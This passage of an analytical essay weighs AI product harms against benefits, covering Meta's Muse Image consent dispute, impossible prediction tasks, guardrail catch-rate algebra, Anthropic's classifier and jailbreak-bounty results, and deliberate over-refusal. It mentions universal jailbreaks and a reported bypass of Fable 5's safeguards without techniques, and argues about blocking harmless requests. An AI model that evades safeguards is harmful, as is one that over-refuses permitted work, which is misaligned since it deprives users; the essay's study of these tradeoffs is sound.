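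Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* reported that Meta defended the tool by pointing to protections against "violent, sexual, or defamatory imagery of real people". Even if those protections worked perfectly, they would not answer the main complaint. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected that people would find their faces had become "raw material for someone else's AI experiment", which is as true of a tasteful birthday card as of an insulting picture. The feature therefore harmed people who had not agreed to the use of their faces, even when it worked as intended.

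The harm was usually much smaller than that of a fake nude. Friends have long cut up one another's photographs for birthday cards, and some account holders would have been delighted by the pictures. But a user could also have made a picture of a teacher at a party she never attended, with nothing violent, sexual or obviously defamatory for a filter to detect.

Unlike the nudification tool, the feature would have kept much of its usefulness without the unwanted pictures. Most of the uses Meta suggested involve people who would probably say yes, such as party guests or project partners. Meta could also have designed the feature so that nobody's photographs could appear until that person had turned the setting on.

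Several critics asked for that. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey report in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* that SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, called anything short of "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable. The talent agency CAA wanted documented consent and a way for artists to restrict and monitor the use of their likeness. Meta already had an example of this in its own products. People who want AI pictures of themselves supply their own photographs, and under Meta's *AI Disclosures* they can disable the feature by deleting those photographs.

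An opt-in switch would still have left two problems. An Instagram account contains pictures of other people, and its owner can't consent for them. eWeek's *Meta's Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent* also pointed out that Meta had not explained how the tool would treat a child shown in an adult's public post. Meta could have dealt with both problems by using only photographs that the account's owner had supplied for the purpose and that showed nobody else.

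The other problem is that a single switch covers every later picture. A woman who turned it on for a friend's invitation would also have let a stranger put her in an advertisement. The feature could instead let her approve each picture before anyone else sees it, or at least limit the permission to people she knows. Either arrangement would be slower than typing an @ sign, but closer to messaging a friend for a photograph, which involves asking permission.

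With those two changes, an opt-in version would probably have been acceptable, so the fault was in the design. Meta did not explain in its update why it removed the feature instead of changing the default. Perhaps too few people would have opted in to make the feature worthwhile. If Meta wanted a tool that worked on nearly any public account, then the lack of consent was part of the concept, and an opt-in could not have fixed it.

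### Systems that cannot do what they claim

The question about harm and success applies only to products that can succeed, and some can't. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper in which they claimed to predict whether someone was a criminal from their face, "with no racial bias". The Coalition for Critical Technology replied in an open letter that the only plausible link between appearance and crime comes from biases in who gets labelled a criminal.

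*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to illustrate what it calls impossible tasks. The paper examines 283 reported failures of AI and related systems from 2012 to 2021 and sorts them by cause. Many had causes that an engineer could address. For example, a wave of the hand could accidentally switch off one smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, and the maker had included no failsafe. But no system built for an impossible task will work.

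Some tasks, such as reading criminality from a face, are conceptually impossible because nothing connects the data with what the system is supposed to predict. Others are practically impossible because the necessary data don't exist. Raji and colleagues put many predictive policing tools in this second group. These tools need accurate records of when and where crimes occur, but police records reflect which victims report crimes and where officers patrol.

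Guardrails can't make a score predict something it has no relation to. Suppose that a face-reading score is unrelated to crime and that 2 in every 100 people scanned will commit one. The operator can raise the threshold so that the system flags fewer people, but on average 2 in every 100 of those flagged will still be future offenders, the same share as among everyone scanned. A human reviewer who sees only the face and the score has no information with which to correct the score. An audit for bias might ensure that the system flags equal shares of every ethnic group, but within each group it would still be picking out future offenders no better than chance.

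Test results can hide the problem. If the developers train the system on photographs of convicted people, it may learn which people the police tend to arrest and the courts tend to convict. It would then score well on more photographs from the same source. Buyers would take that score as evidence that the system can recognise dangerous people, although it would show only that the system can reproduce past convictions.

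The argument against a product that doesn't work is shorter than the one against a nudification tool, because the product has no real benefit to weigh against the harm. Raji and colleagues write that such a product "does not deserve its spot on the market". A maker who sells it may also be deceiving customers, which American consumer protection law already forbids.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), an expert survey, reproduces this classification of failures but warns that it can be hard to say definitively which tasks are impossible. Raji and colleagues concede that the case for calling a task impossible sometimes rests on controversial philosophical or moral grounds. Some judgements about AI can also age quickly. In 2022 Raji and colleagues accepted that the threats from language models were credible but wrote that worries centred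 on "hyped narratives" about hyper-realistic online content, and realistic synthetic pictures are now a routine product.

A better model can overturn a claim that systems perform badly. The objection to reading criminality from faces doesn't weaken as models improve, because no model can extract information that the data don't contain. A claim that a task is impossible in practice falls between these two, because someone might one day collect the missing data.

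### Predictions about people's lives

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader claim about predictive optimization, which it defines as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. A court might use it to decide who stays in jail before trial, or a bank to decide who gets a loan. The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight influential systems to study in detail. They looked for seven flaws and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system.

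Several of the flaws concern the prediction itself. Optum's ImpactPro, which selects patients for extra care, used predicted cost as a stand-in for illness, but people with poor access to care cost less than their illness would suggest. A tool may also be used in a place unlike those its training data came from. A risk assessment for defendants was trained on cases from 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that used it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases. The tool's thresholds were badly wrong there, so courts detained too many people.

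Some events are hard to predict. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed an accuracy score between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An outside study later measured 0.63.

Even an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. If a court demands higher bail from a defendant because a tool predicts reoffending, the higher bail can make reoffending more likely. People also change their behaviour to suit a score. One proposal would have given donated kidneys to the patients likely to live longest with them. This would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed while they were young, and so discouraged young patients from looking after their kidneys.

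The lack of a proper appeals process is the flaw that best fits the second premise of the main argument. A person whom a system wrongly accuses needs a way to contest the decision, but a serious appeal takes an official's time, and developers sell these systems largely on the time they save. According to Wang and colleagues, a Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often based on incorrect data, and the parents had no recourse. Proper appeals would have helped the parents but also used up much of the saving that made the system attractive.

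Wang and colleagues concluded that people should regard any system of this kind as illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws. Campaigners now usually have to prove that a system does harm, but this proposal would require the developer to prove that it doesn't before going ahead.

There is still a serious case for prediction. The usual alternatives are human judgement, which is inconsistent and often biased, and bureaucratic rules, which can be crude. Johnson and Zhang, whose work Wang and colleagues discuss, point out that officials often choose a welfare programme's criteria by intuition and never test whether they work. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that some decisions need only a good forecast. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know whether it will rain, and carrying it won't affect the weather.

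Wang and colleagues reply that officials could test their rules, and that simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning. They also say they found no real policy problem like the umbrella example, because the best response to a prediction about a person is rarely obvious.

That is a better reply to the umbrella example than to the comparison with human judgement. If nobody can reliably predict who will reoffend, a judge who relies on experience can't either, and the judge will still have to decide whom to release. Some of the flaws also look repairable one at a time, for example by choosing a better measure than cost or retraining a tool on local cases. Wang and colleagues argue that the flaws are most damaging together and that developers can't remove them without losing what makes the approach appealing. Their evidence is a good reason to make developers prove that a system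 beats the existing method, including its appeals, but a weaker reason to ban the whole category. They also leave developers a chance to justify individual systems.

### Should a company fix or drop a system that doesn't work?

In *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, Sharma (2024) calls systems that attempt impossible tasks "Impossible AI" and looks at how American policymakers have treated them. The main examples are tools that claim to read emotion or personality, predict crime, or infer gender or sexuality. One company, Faception, says it can tell from a face whether someone is a terrorist, and has advertised its method as "objective like blood testing".

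Sharma warns critics not to argue as if such products worked. A campaigner who complains that an emotion-recognition tool is less accurate for older people invites its maker to collect more pictures of older people. If the tool can't read anyone's feelings, the maker will have spent money without helping anyone, and the product will look more respectable. Critics should first ask whether the product works at all.

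Sharma acknowledges that the category's boundaries are unclear and its classifications potentially contentious, and does not insist on banning everything in it. Many computer scientists, for example, work on emotion recognition and regard its errors as ordinary technical problems. The Brookings Institution, a research group in Washington, called for a ban on its use by federal law enforcement but not for a complete ban, because it thought some uses might be valuable and deserved more research.

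Part of the disagreement comes from what makers claim their products can do. Camera software that detects smiles can work well, and photographers have a use for it. If an employer buys the same software to find out which workers are unhappy, the software has to infer feelings from expressions, and people smile when they are miserable. The maker could fix the product by claiming only that it detects smiles, but the employer might then have no reason to buy it.

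### One tool, two descriptions

Whether a harm counts as built-in or reducible depends partly on how the tool's function is described, just as a court's view of a product's function affects whether a safer alternative exists. A nudification tool is also an image editor, and a maker who calls it that can present fake nudes as misuse that a filter can address.

Meta called Muse Image a "useful creative tool", while *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images* (Moon, 2026) described it as a way to create "AI deepfakes" of any public account. Meta's description focuses on the person making an invitation, and Moon's on the person who appears on it without having agreed. Neither description shows how often people used the feature in either way.

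A very general description of a product, such as "processes pictures", makes almost any harm look mitigable. Describing a general photo editor very narrowly, as a tool for putting politicians at fights, would make that harm look built in, because a safeguard against it would leave nothing to sell. A useful description falls between these extremes and states why customers choose this product over its rivals. People who only want to brighten a holiday picture have many editors to choose from, so they probably don't account for the sales of one advertised as able to remove clothes.

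A product's design, advertising and usage records can narrow the disagreement over what it is for. A company that believes it sells an image editor can also test that belief with a one-month block on edits that undress people, counting how many customers cancel.

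## What a guardrail cannot detect, and how good it would have to be

Even a developer that knows exactly what its product is for can't tell what a particular customer wants to do with it. Suppose a woman deciding what to buy for the summer uploads a beach photograph of herself to a photo editor and asks for a smaller bikini. A man she used to date then uploads the same photograph and makes the same request. A filter that reads only the text and the image has to give both the same answer, because neither request shows who sent it or whether the woman agreed.

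Consent, identity, age and intent are the facts most often missing from a guardrail's input. A more accurate classifier can't recover them, just as a better model can't infer criminality from a face.

### The same request from different people

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that safety depends on the setting in which people use a model, and that the model usually has too little information about that setting. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention a project deadline and ask the reader to click. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model never receives. To avoid writing any phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Homework poses a similar problem because an essay question looks the same whether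 a student or a teacher typed it.

The essay originally listed intimate images made without consent as an exception, meaning content that a model could recognise as harmful from the content alone. This was corrected after a reader objected. A model doesn't know whether the person consented, so it can avoid making such images only by refusing to make any intimate images. The essay presents this as a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

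Some content is harmful whoever asks for it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of AI-made images of child sexual abuse, which no further context could make acceptable. Cullen (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, so blanket statements either way don't help. The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly want more defences where attacks land, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. This approach works well for phishing, because a scanner can delete the message before anyone opens it, but less well for a fake nude, which classmates may have passed around before any website can remove it.

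Security testing has the same difficulty as email. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explained what its filters block by sorting cybersecurity tasks into four groups, from prohibited to benign. The hardest group to handle is "high-risk dual use", which includes breaking into a network to test its defences. Security professionals do this for clients, but criminals break into networks in the same way. Anthropic writes that the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

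In biology, even the purpose of an experiment can be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

### What it costs to find out

A developer can collect some of the missing facts. A photo editor could ask the person in a picture to approve each edit, as Meta might have done with Muse Image. Suppose 3 million of its 10 million daily edits show somebody other than the user, and each approval takes 30 seconds. People would spend 25,000 hours a day approving edits. Asking only about edits that change bodies or clothing would save most of that time. The service would still have to check that the person who approved the edit is the person in the picture, which probably means comparing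 faces and storing sensitive records.

Checking a customer's profession takes staff time. In 2025 Anthropic said it vetted users by hand before exempting them from its weapons filters, looking at the organisation's legitimacy, its compliance with company policy and its information security. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only select institutions that have service agreements with the company. A university laboratory can go through this process more easily than a freelance security tester. Verifying a profession also doesn't show that a particular job is legitimate, because a qualified tester can attack a company that never hired her. The model can't check her claim that she was hired either. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the company's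 Opus 5.

A developer may suddenly need information about its users it never planned to collect. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

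Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is much easier to judge an account after hundreds of queries than to judge each query as it arrives, particularly if an attack has already happened and an analyst can trace it back. But this requires the service to keep the queries, which a bank or hospital may not want. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a compromise in which business customers store the data on cloud infrastructure they control and, by default, carry out any human review themselves.

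No record can establish a customer's intent, because customers can lie about it or change their minds later. A man might make an affectionate picture of his girlfriend with her agreement, then use it to threaten her after they separate.

### Ten million edits a day

Suppose an AI photo editor handles 10 million edits a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is abusive. Its filter catches 99% of the abuse and wrongly blocks 1% of innocent requests. That catch rate is realistic, since about 1% of OpenAI's deliberately provocative test prompts produced a violating image that passed every check.

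The filter stops 9,900 of the 10,000 abusive requests and lets 100 through. It also refuses 99,900 of the 9,990,000 innocent requests. In total, it refuses 109,800 requests a day, and only about 9% of those refusals are correct because innocent requests are so much more common than abusive ones.

A refusal is therefore weak evidence against a customer, and a service that closed every account after one refusal would mostly punish innocent people. If the filter wrongly blocked 0.1% of innocent requests instead of 1%, about half of its refusals would be correct, but 100 abusive pictures would still get through.

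The 99% applies to a single attempt, and someone who fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 18% after 20 attempts (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 63% after 100.

Real attempts aren't independent. A filter that blocks a request will usually block it again, so resubmitting it unchanged may barely raise a user's chance of success above the original 1%. But people learn from refusals, and a method that works once may keep working. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines these as prompting methods that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. Anyone who has such a method can expect to succeed almost every time. Repeated attempts also help the service, because a run of refusals gives it better grounds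 to close the account.

### The break-even catch rate

Whether 99% is good enough depends on what the innocent pictures are worth and how much harm the abusive ones do. Let N be the number of requests, m the share that are abusive, d the share of abuse that the guardrail catches, and h the average harm when an abusive request succeeds. The residual harm is:

N·m·(1 − d)·h

For innocent users, let b be the benefit of a successful request, f the share of innocent requests that the guardrail refuses, and c the cost of each wrongful refusal, including both the lost benefit and the annoyance. The benefit after wrongful refusals is:

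N·(1 − m)·(b − f·c)

Releasing the product does more good than harm if this benefit is larger than the residual harm. The break-even catch rate, d*, is the value of d at which they are equal:

d* = 1 − (1 − m)·(b − f·c) / (m·h)

N cancels out, so a popular service needs the same catch rate as an obscure one, although it will have more victims. If f·c is greater than b, wrongful refusals harm innocent users more than the product benefits them. The required catch rate is then above 100%, so no guardrail with that many false alarms could justify the release.

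Suppose an innocent edit is worth 10 cents more to its user than the next best alternative, and a wrongful refusal costs 20 cents. If, as before, 1 request in 1,000 is abusive and the guardrail refuses 1% of innocent requests, how good the guardrail has to be depends on how severe the harm is. The dollar values in this table are invented to show the effect.

| Harm if one abusive request succeeds | Share of abuse the guardrail must catch |
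|---|---|
| $200, for an insulting picture | 51% |
| $10,000, for a fake nude | 99.02% |
| $100 million, for help with a mass-casualty weapon | 99.9999% |

A filter that catches 99% of harmful requests is far better than it needs to be for insults and falls slightly short for fake nudes. For weapons, it lets through about 10,000 times too many. The weapons figure assumes that an attack would do $100 billion of damage, that any one successful request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to it, and that 1 request in 1,000 is a serious attempt to build such a weapon. Serious attempts are surely rarer than that, but even if they were 1 in a million, the filter would have to catch 99.9% of them. Nobody knows either probability well, and a hundredfold error in either would change the acceptable miss rate a hundredfold. A cautious developer should therefore aim well above the calculated catch rate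 when the worst outcome is a catastrophe.

Averages can also make a risky function look acceptable. The 10,000 abusive edits are unlikely to be spread evenly across all types of edit. Suppose they all fall among 100,000 requests to change someone's body or clothing. Then 1 in 10 of those requests is abusive, and the required rate for fake nudes rises from 99.02% to 99.99%. The developer might do better to remove body edits and keep everything else. In a dedicated nudification tool, where the harm is built in, perhaps 9 requests in 10 are abusive. Its guardrail could miss only about one abusive request in a million, so it would refuse nearly everything its customers wanted.

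The information problem limits which combinations of d and f a developer can achieve. When abusive and innocent requests look identical, a filter that refuses half of them catches half the abuse and also refuses half the innocent requests, so d and f are equal. Each extra refusal then has the same expected gain and the same expected cost, so the developer should refuse either all such requests or none. Refusing all of them is better if:

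m·h > (1 − m)·c

If half of all requests for intimate pictures of real people are made without those people's consent, the harm on the left side is enormous and the developer should block all such requests. If 1 in 10,000 email requests is for phishing and each phishing email does $50 of harm, the left side is half a cent and the right side is about 20 cents, so the developer should allow email requests. Narayanan and Kapoor reached the same two conclusions without the algebra.

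The harm h should include only what the product adds to what people could already do. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor reported that openly downloadable models added substantial risk for intimate images but little for automated discovery of software flaws. The second finding is now out of date. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 finds and exploits such flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company's draft scale for rating jailbreaks has five levels, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below, and a rating depends on what other tools can do at the time. A jailbreak that found the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. The same result today would rate zero because every scanner detects that flaw.

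Some people will reject the calculation because it lets many small conveniences outweigh a few serious injuries. If the photo editor's filter improved to 99.5%, the product would pass the rule even though 50 people a day, or more than 18,000 a year, would have fake nudes made of them. Someone who finds that intolerable could set a maximum number of victims instead. N would then no longer cancel out, and a larger service would need a better guardrail. The rule is more convincing as a reason not to release, because even someone willing to trade one person's humiliation for another's convenience can't defend a product that fails it.

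### How good the best classifiers are

The most detailed public measurements concern weapons. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a model may and may not discuss. For example, it allowed explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. They used a language model to generate many examples of allowed and prohibited content and trained two classifiers on them. One checked the user's request, and the other scored the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through.

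Researchers invited 405 people to try to get past an early version of a guardrail and obtain answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. That version refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for everyday use, so the researchers built a more practical one and tested it automatically.

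*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that takes much less compute to run. A simple detector, called a probe, reads signals the guarded model already produces while it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which scores the question and answer together. The system then combines both scores. This table uses figures from the two papers and from Anthropic's summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

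| Measure | First generation, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 4.4% of automated test attacks, against 86% with no classifiers | One serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts by human testers |
| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.38 percentage points more than before | 0.05% of all queries |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The two results for attacks are not comparable. The 4.4% is measured per attempt, while the 2026 test counted a vulnerability only when one method got substantial answers to more than five of eight questions. A developer therefore could not use the 2026 result as the miss rate in the formula. A separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges provides a closer equivalent. The best probe alone missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in that test, and adding a small classifier lowered the rate further.

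Cunningham and colleagues also tested a version of the older design under similar conditions, and testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. At that rate they would have found three or four in 198,000, so finding only one in the new design is encouraging but might be partly luck. The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% owes less to the new design than it seems to, because their version of the older system refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic and two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The new design's clearest improvement is that it costs less to run.

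No filter is likely to be perfect. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) sees no foolproof way to prevent harmful use.

These classifiers work as well as they do partly because instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a classifier can detect the danger in the text itself. Classifiers are unlikely to do as well at detecting whether the person in a photo consented to an edit, which the request may not show. A photo editor also receives more abusive requests. If 1 request in 1,000 is abusive, a filter that refused only 0.05% of all requests would miss at least half of the abusive ones.

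### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

When a classifier can't separate two kinds of request, its developer can still choose which mistakes to make. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls these requests a "safety margin". For Fable 5, released in June 2026, it made the cybersecurity margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The company later acknowledged many users' complaints that the safeguards were too broad.

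Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that the only way to ensure that a model never helped bioterrorists was for it to refuse to assist with any bioengineering, and they meant this to show the limits of safeguards inside models. They also wrote that information on creating pathogens was already easy to find online, and that the hard parts were practical steps such as culturing cells. AI might help with those steps, they wrote, as it does with most skilled work. Anthropic has since judged that its September model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. When the potential harm is that severe, a guardrail can pass the break-even test even with a very high rate of wrongful refusals.

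The company made those refusals less harmful to users by sending each blocked biology request to Opus 5, a less capable model, which lowers c in the formula. In August it rewrote the biology filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, and diverted biology requests fell by about 85% in its tests. People can now ask Fable 5 about their blood tests, but the filter still diverts professional research in fields such as virology and toxicology.

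Anthropic also reported that, with Fable 5.1, released in September, programmers using its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. Part of that drop came from a policy change rather than a more accurate filter, because the company began allowing the model to look for software flaws.

After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. According to Anthropic, weaker models already available could find the same flaws, so the extra refusals probably prevented little harm.

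A benchmark gives a rough measure of how much over-refusal reduces performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, the more restricted Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%. Fable's filters diverted cybersecurity and biology tasks to a weaker model, which probably explains most of the gap.

The company kept this arrangement in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a heavily guarded model for everyone and a less restricted one for organisations that apply through its verification programmes. Verification can spare a vaccine researcher many wrongful refusals because the missing facts are mostly about the researcher. It would help a photo editor much less because the main missing fact is whether somebody else agreed.

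## Refusing to build, or building a less harmful version

A developer that can't build a good enough guardrail may decide not to make the product, or it may make the least harmful version it can, reasoning that people will otherwise get something worse from someone else. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman compares these two positions, refusal and harm reduction, in an essay for Prospect, *Want to stop harmful tech?* (2023). He discusses architects who design prisons, then researchers who work on algorithms for criminal courts.

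### Architects and execution chambers

In 2003 Raphael Sperry, founder of Architects/Designers/Planners for Social Responsibility, started a campaign against designing prisons. Sperry and colleagues argued that good design matters little "when the people inside are unjustly incarcerated in the first place". Supporters of harm reduction replied that America would go on imprisoning people, and that if humane architects turned the work down, architects who cared less about human rights would take it. They argued that humane architects should therefore at least make the buildings less cruel.

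Sperry's side partly succeeded in December 2020, when the American Institute of Architects (AIA) prohibited its members from designing execution chambers or spaces for torture, including long-term solitary confinement (Death Penalty Information Center, *National Architects Association Amends Ethics Rules to Prohibit Design of Execution Chambers*). Members may still design other parts of prisons. The rule is mandatory, and Malin (2020) notes that the heaviest penalty for breaking it is loss of membership.

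When contractors in Idaho refused to convert the state's execution chamber for a firing squad, they apparently delayed the project but didn't stop it. The state had decided on the conversion after executioners tried eight times in 2024 to get a needle into a prisoner's veins and gave up. The Independent reports that the first attempt at the conversion failed because contractors were unwilling to do the work. The state later found firms that would. The campaign group Worth Rises says that one of them, Elevatus Architecture, belongs to the AIA and is violating the AIA's code. Fixler reports in *Idaho eyes restart of death row executions as firing squad draws near* that the chamber was nearly complete by May 2026.

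### Algorithms for pretrial release

American courts often use risk assessment tools, whose scores are meant to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. In 2016 a team including MIT researcher Chelsea Barabas planned a platform for checking these tools for errors and bias. The team hoped better tools would lead judges to release more people.

*Refusal in Data Ethics* (Barabas, 2022) describes a team that invited a group of community organisers to help design its platform. The organisers declined, objecting that the tools studied only the accused, when the main problem was a punitive courtroom culture. American law makes pretrial detention the exception, yet judges increasingly treat it as routine. The team dropped its plan and instead built a tool that estimated the risk that a given judge would unlawfully detain someone. Such a score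 is useful only if somebody with power over judges acts on it, but it directs attention to the people who make the decision.

Barabas thinks that improving a harmful system's tools can strengthen it, and calls improvements that do so "reformist reforms", a term borrowed from the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore. This position still allows some partial improvements. Zuckerman quotes Sharlyn Grace, a lawyer and organiser who wants to "shrink the system now" while campaigners still lack the power to end it. An engineer could therefore ask whether a less harmful version would shrink the system or make it harder to get rid of later.

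The best argument for pretrial risk assessment algorithms is that they could get people out of jail. In *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Slobogin (2023) argues that courts should usually have to follow a well-validated tool because it is likely to be more accurate than a judge. He presents evidence that this would greatly reduce detention without racially disparate results. That would be a large benefit to people now in jail, and a researcher's refusal to work on the tool offers them nothing comparable.

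So far judges have often ignored the scores. Barabas cites research finding that the tools made no significant difference to release decisions, and Shang (2025), in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*, reports that New York City judges don't follow the recommendations. This counts against tools that only advise, but Slobogin wants the results to be binding in most cases. Binding scores would worsen the danger described in Upturn's *Danger Ahead*, that the tools make a vague idea of "dangerousness" look scientific and prepare the way for more preventive detention.

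The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments* proposes ending secured money bail, which keeps people who can't pay in jail, and releasing most defendants without using an algorithm. If courts did that, few people would need Slobogin's reform. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a court that rejects the algorithm will release more people or go on jailing them as before.

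### "If we don't release it, someone worse will"

Politicians defend arms sales to oppressive governments by saying that those governments would get weapons from somewhere anyway. Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* attributes a version of this to the former British foreign secretary Philip Hammond. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls it the "inconsequence argument" and thinks it will often fail to justify the sales. An AI company that uses the argument to defend a release needs four premises:

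1. A rival will release the product if we don't.
2. The rival's version will be at least as harmful as ours.
3. Our version will displace theirs.
4. Our release won't speed up adoption or weaken the norm against such products.

They fit into one inequality. Let p be the chance that a rival releases the product, R the harm its version would do, and s the share of that harm that the company's own release would prevent. Let H be the harm the company's version does, and A the extra harm from faster adoption or weaker norms. The release reduces total harm only if:

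p·s·R > H + A

Suppose a rival's unguarded site would produce 1,000 fake nudes a day, while the company's guarded photo editor would let 100 through. If the rival is certain to launch and the company's release encourages no imitators, the release has to prevent more than 10% of the rival's fake nudes to reduce the total. If the rival has only an even chance of launching, the threshold rises to 20%. If the release also encourages imitators who produce another 100 a day, it rises to 40%.

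One can estimate p, the probability that people could get the capability elsewhere, by counting the companies that have the necessary model, data and customers, and checking how quickly they copied similar features before. Meta's tool for generating pictures from public Instagram accounts relied on Instagram's own photographs and account names, so a rival could hardly have offered the same feature. For fake nudes made from uploaded photographs, p is close to 1 because people can already make them with downloadable models.

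Comparing R with H requires considering how many people use each product, as well as testing both on the same abusive requests. An obscure site with no filters may do less damage than a popular app whose filters usually work. Some people who would never search for a nudification site might try a button in an app they already have.

The argument for a guarded product is probably weakest on the share s. Somebody who wants a fake nude and gets a refusal has good reason to go back to the unguarded site. The customers who switch will mostly be those who wanted harmless edits, and they weren't causing the harm. A company could check this by comparing the rival's traffic before and after its own launch, and by finding out where refused users go next.

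A release's effect on other companies is harder to measure, but there can be signs of it. Competitors may bring their launches forward or cite the product as a precedent, and app stores may begin accepting things they used to reject. If five companies each believe that the other four will release a product, all five may release it, even if none wanted to go first. Clauses that let a company relax its safety rules when rivals don't follow them carry the same risk. A company that sincerely fears a worse rival should support a rule that binds them both. If it lobbies against one, outsiders have reason to doubt its argument.

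### George the chemist

Even if all four premises are true, taking part may still be wrong. The classic example comes from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health with small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would probably pursue the research more zealously.

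Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences, so they would tell George to accept. Williams doubted this answer and objected even more to the reasoning behind it, which leaves out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", more than for what other people do. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is. If he has to drop it whenever other people's plans change which act has the best consequences, he loses his integrity, by which Williams meant the connection between a person's convictions and actions.

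Williams accepted that consequences can matter. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim can shoot one of twenty prisoners or refuse and let soldiers kill them all. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. But if Jim refused, the captain would be lying if he said that Jim had left him no alternative. A rival that launches a nudification app has likewise made its own choice.

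*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the consequentialist reply. If an engineer takes a job at a petrochemical company, causes no more pollution than whoever would otherwise have had the job, and gives much of the salary to good causes, nobody is worse off and some people are better off. Almost everyone admires Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately less efficiently than a replacement would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. On integrity, MacAskill argues that a commitment can rest on a mistake, so a person who avoids oil companies out of concern for the climate should ask what would actually help the climate.

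MacAskill mostly acknowledges the limits of this reply. He grants, at least for the sake of argument, that Williams is right about George, and he doesn't defend "reprehensible" careers such as child trafficking. Part of his defence also requires the harm to be an unintended side effect, whereas the maker of a nudification tool sells the harmful picture itself. A replacement may also harm different people. If a guarded tool attracts new users, some of the women they target would otherwise have been left alone, and those women are worse off even if a rival would have harmed somebody else. Schindler helped by making his factories work badly, but a nudification company that did the same would lose its customers to the rival it meant to displace.

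MacAskill warns that people who take a lucrative job for good reasons may absorb their colleagues' values, and suggests that they bind themselves in advance with a public promise or a legal deed. A company that enters a harmful market to improve it could similarly publish beforehand which results would make it withdraw.

Williams considered whether George's choice might set an example and decided that George was too obscure for that to matter. But competitors and regulators watch what a large AI company launches, so its refusal might set an example. Even a strict consequentialist therefore has a reason to favor refusal that didn't apply in George's case.

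### The case for release

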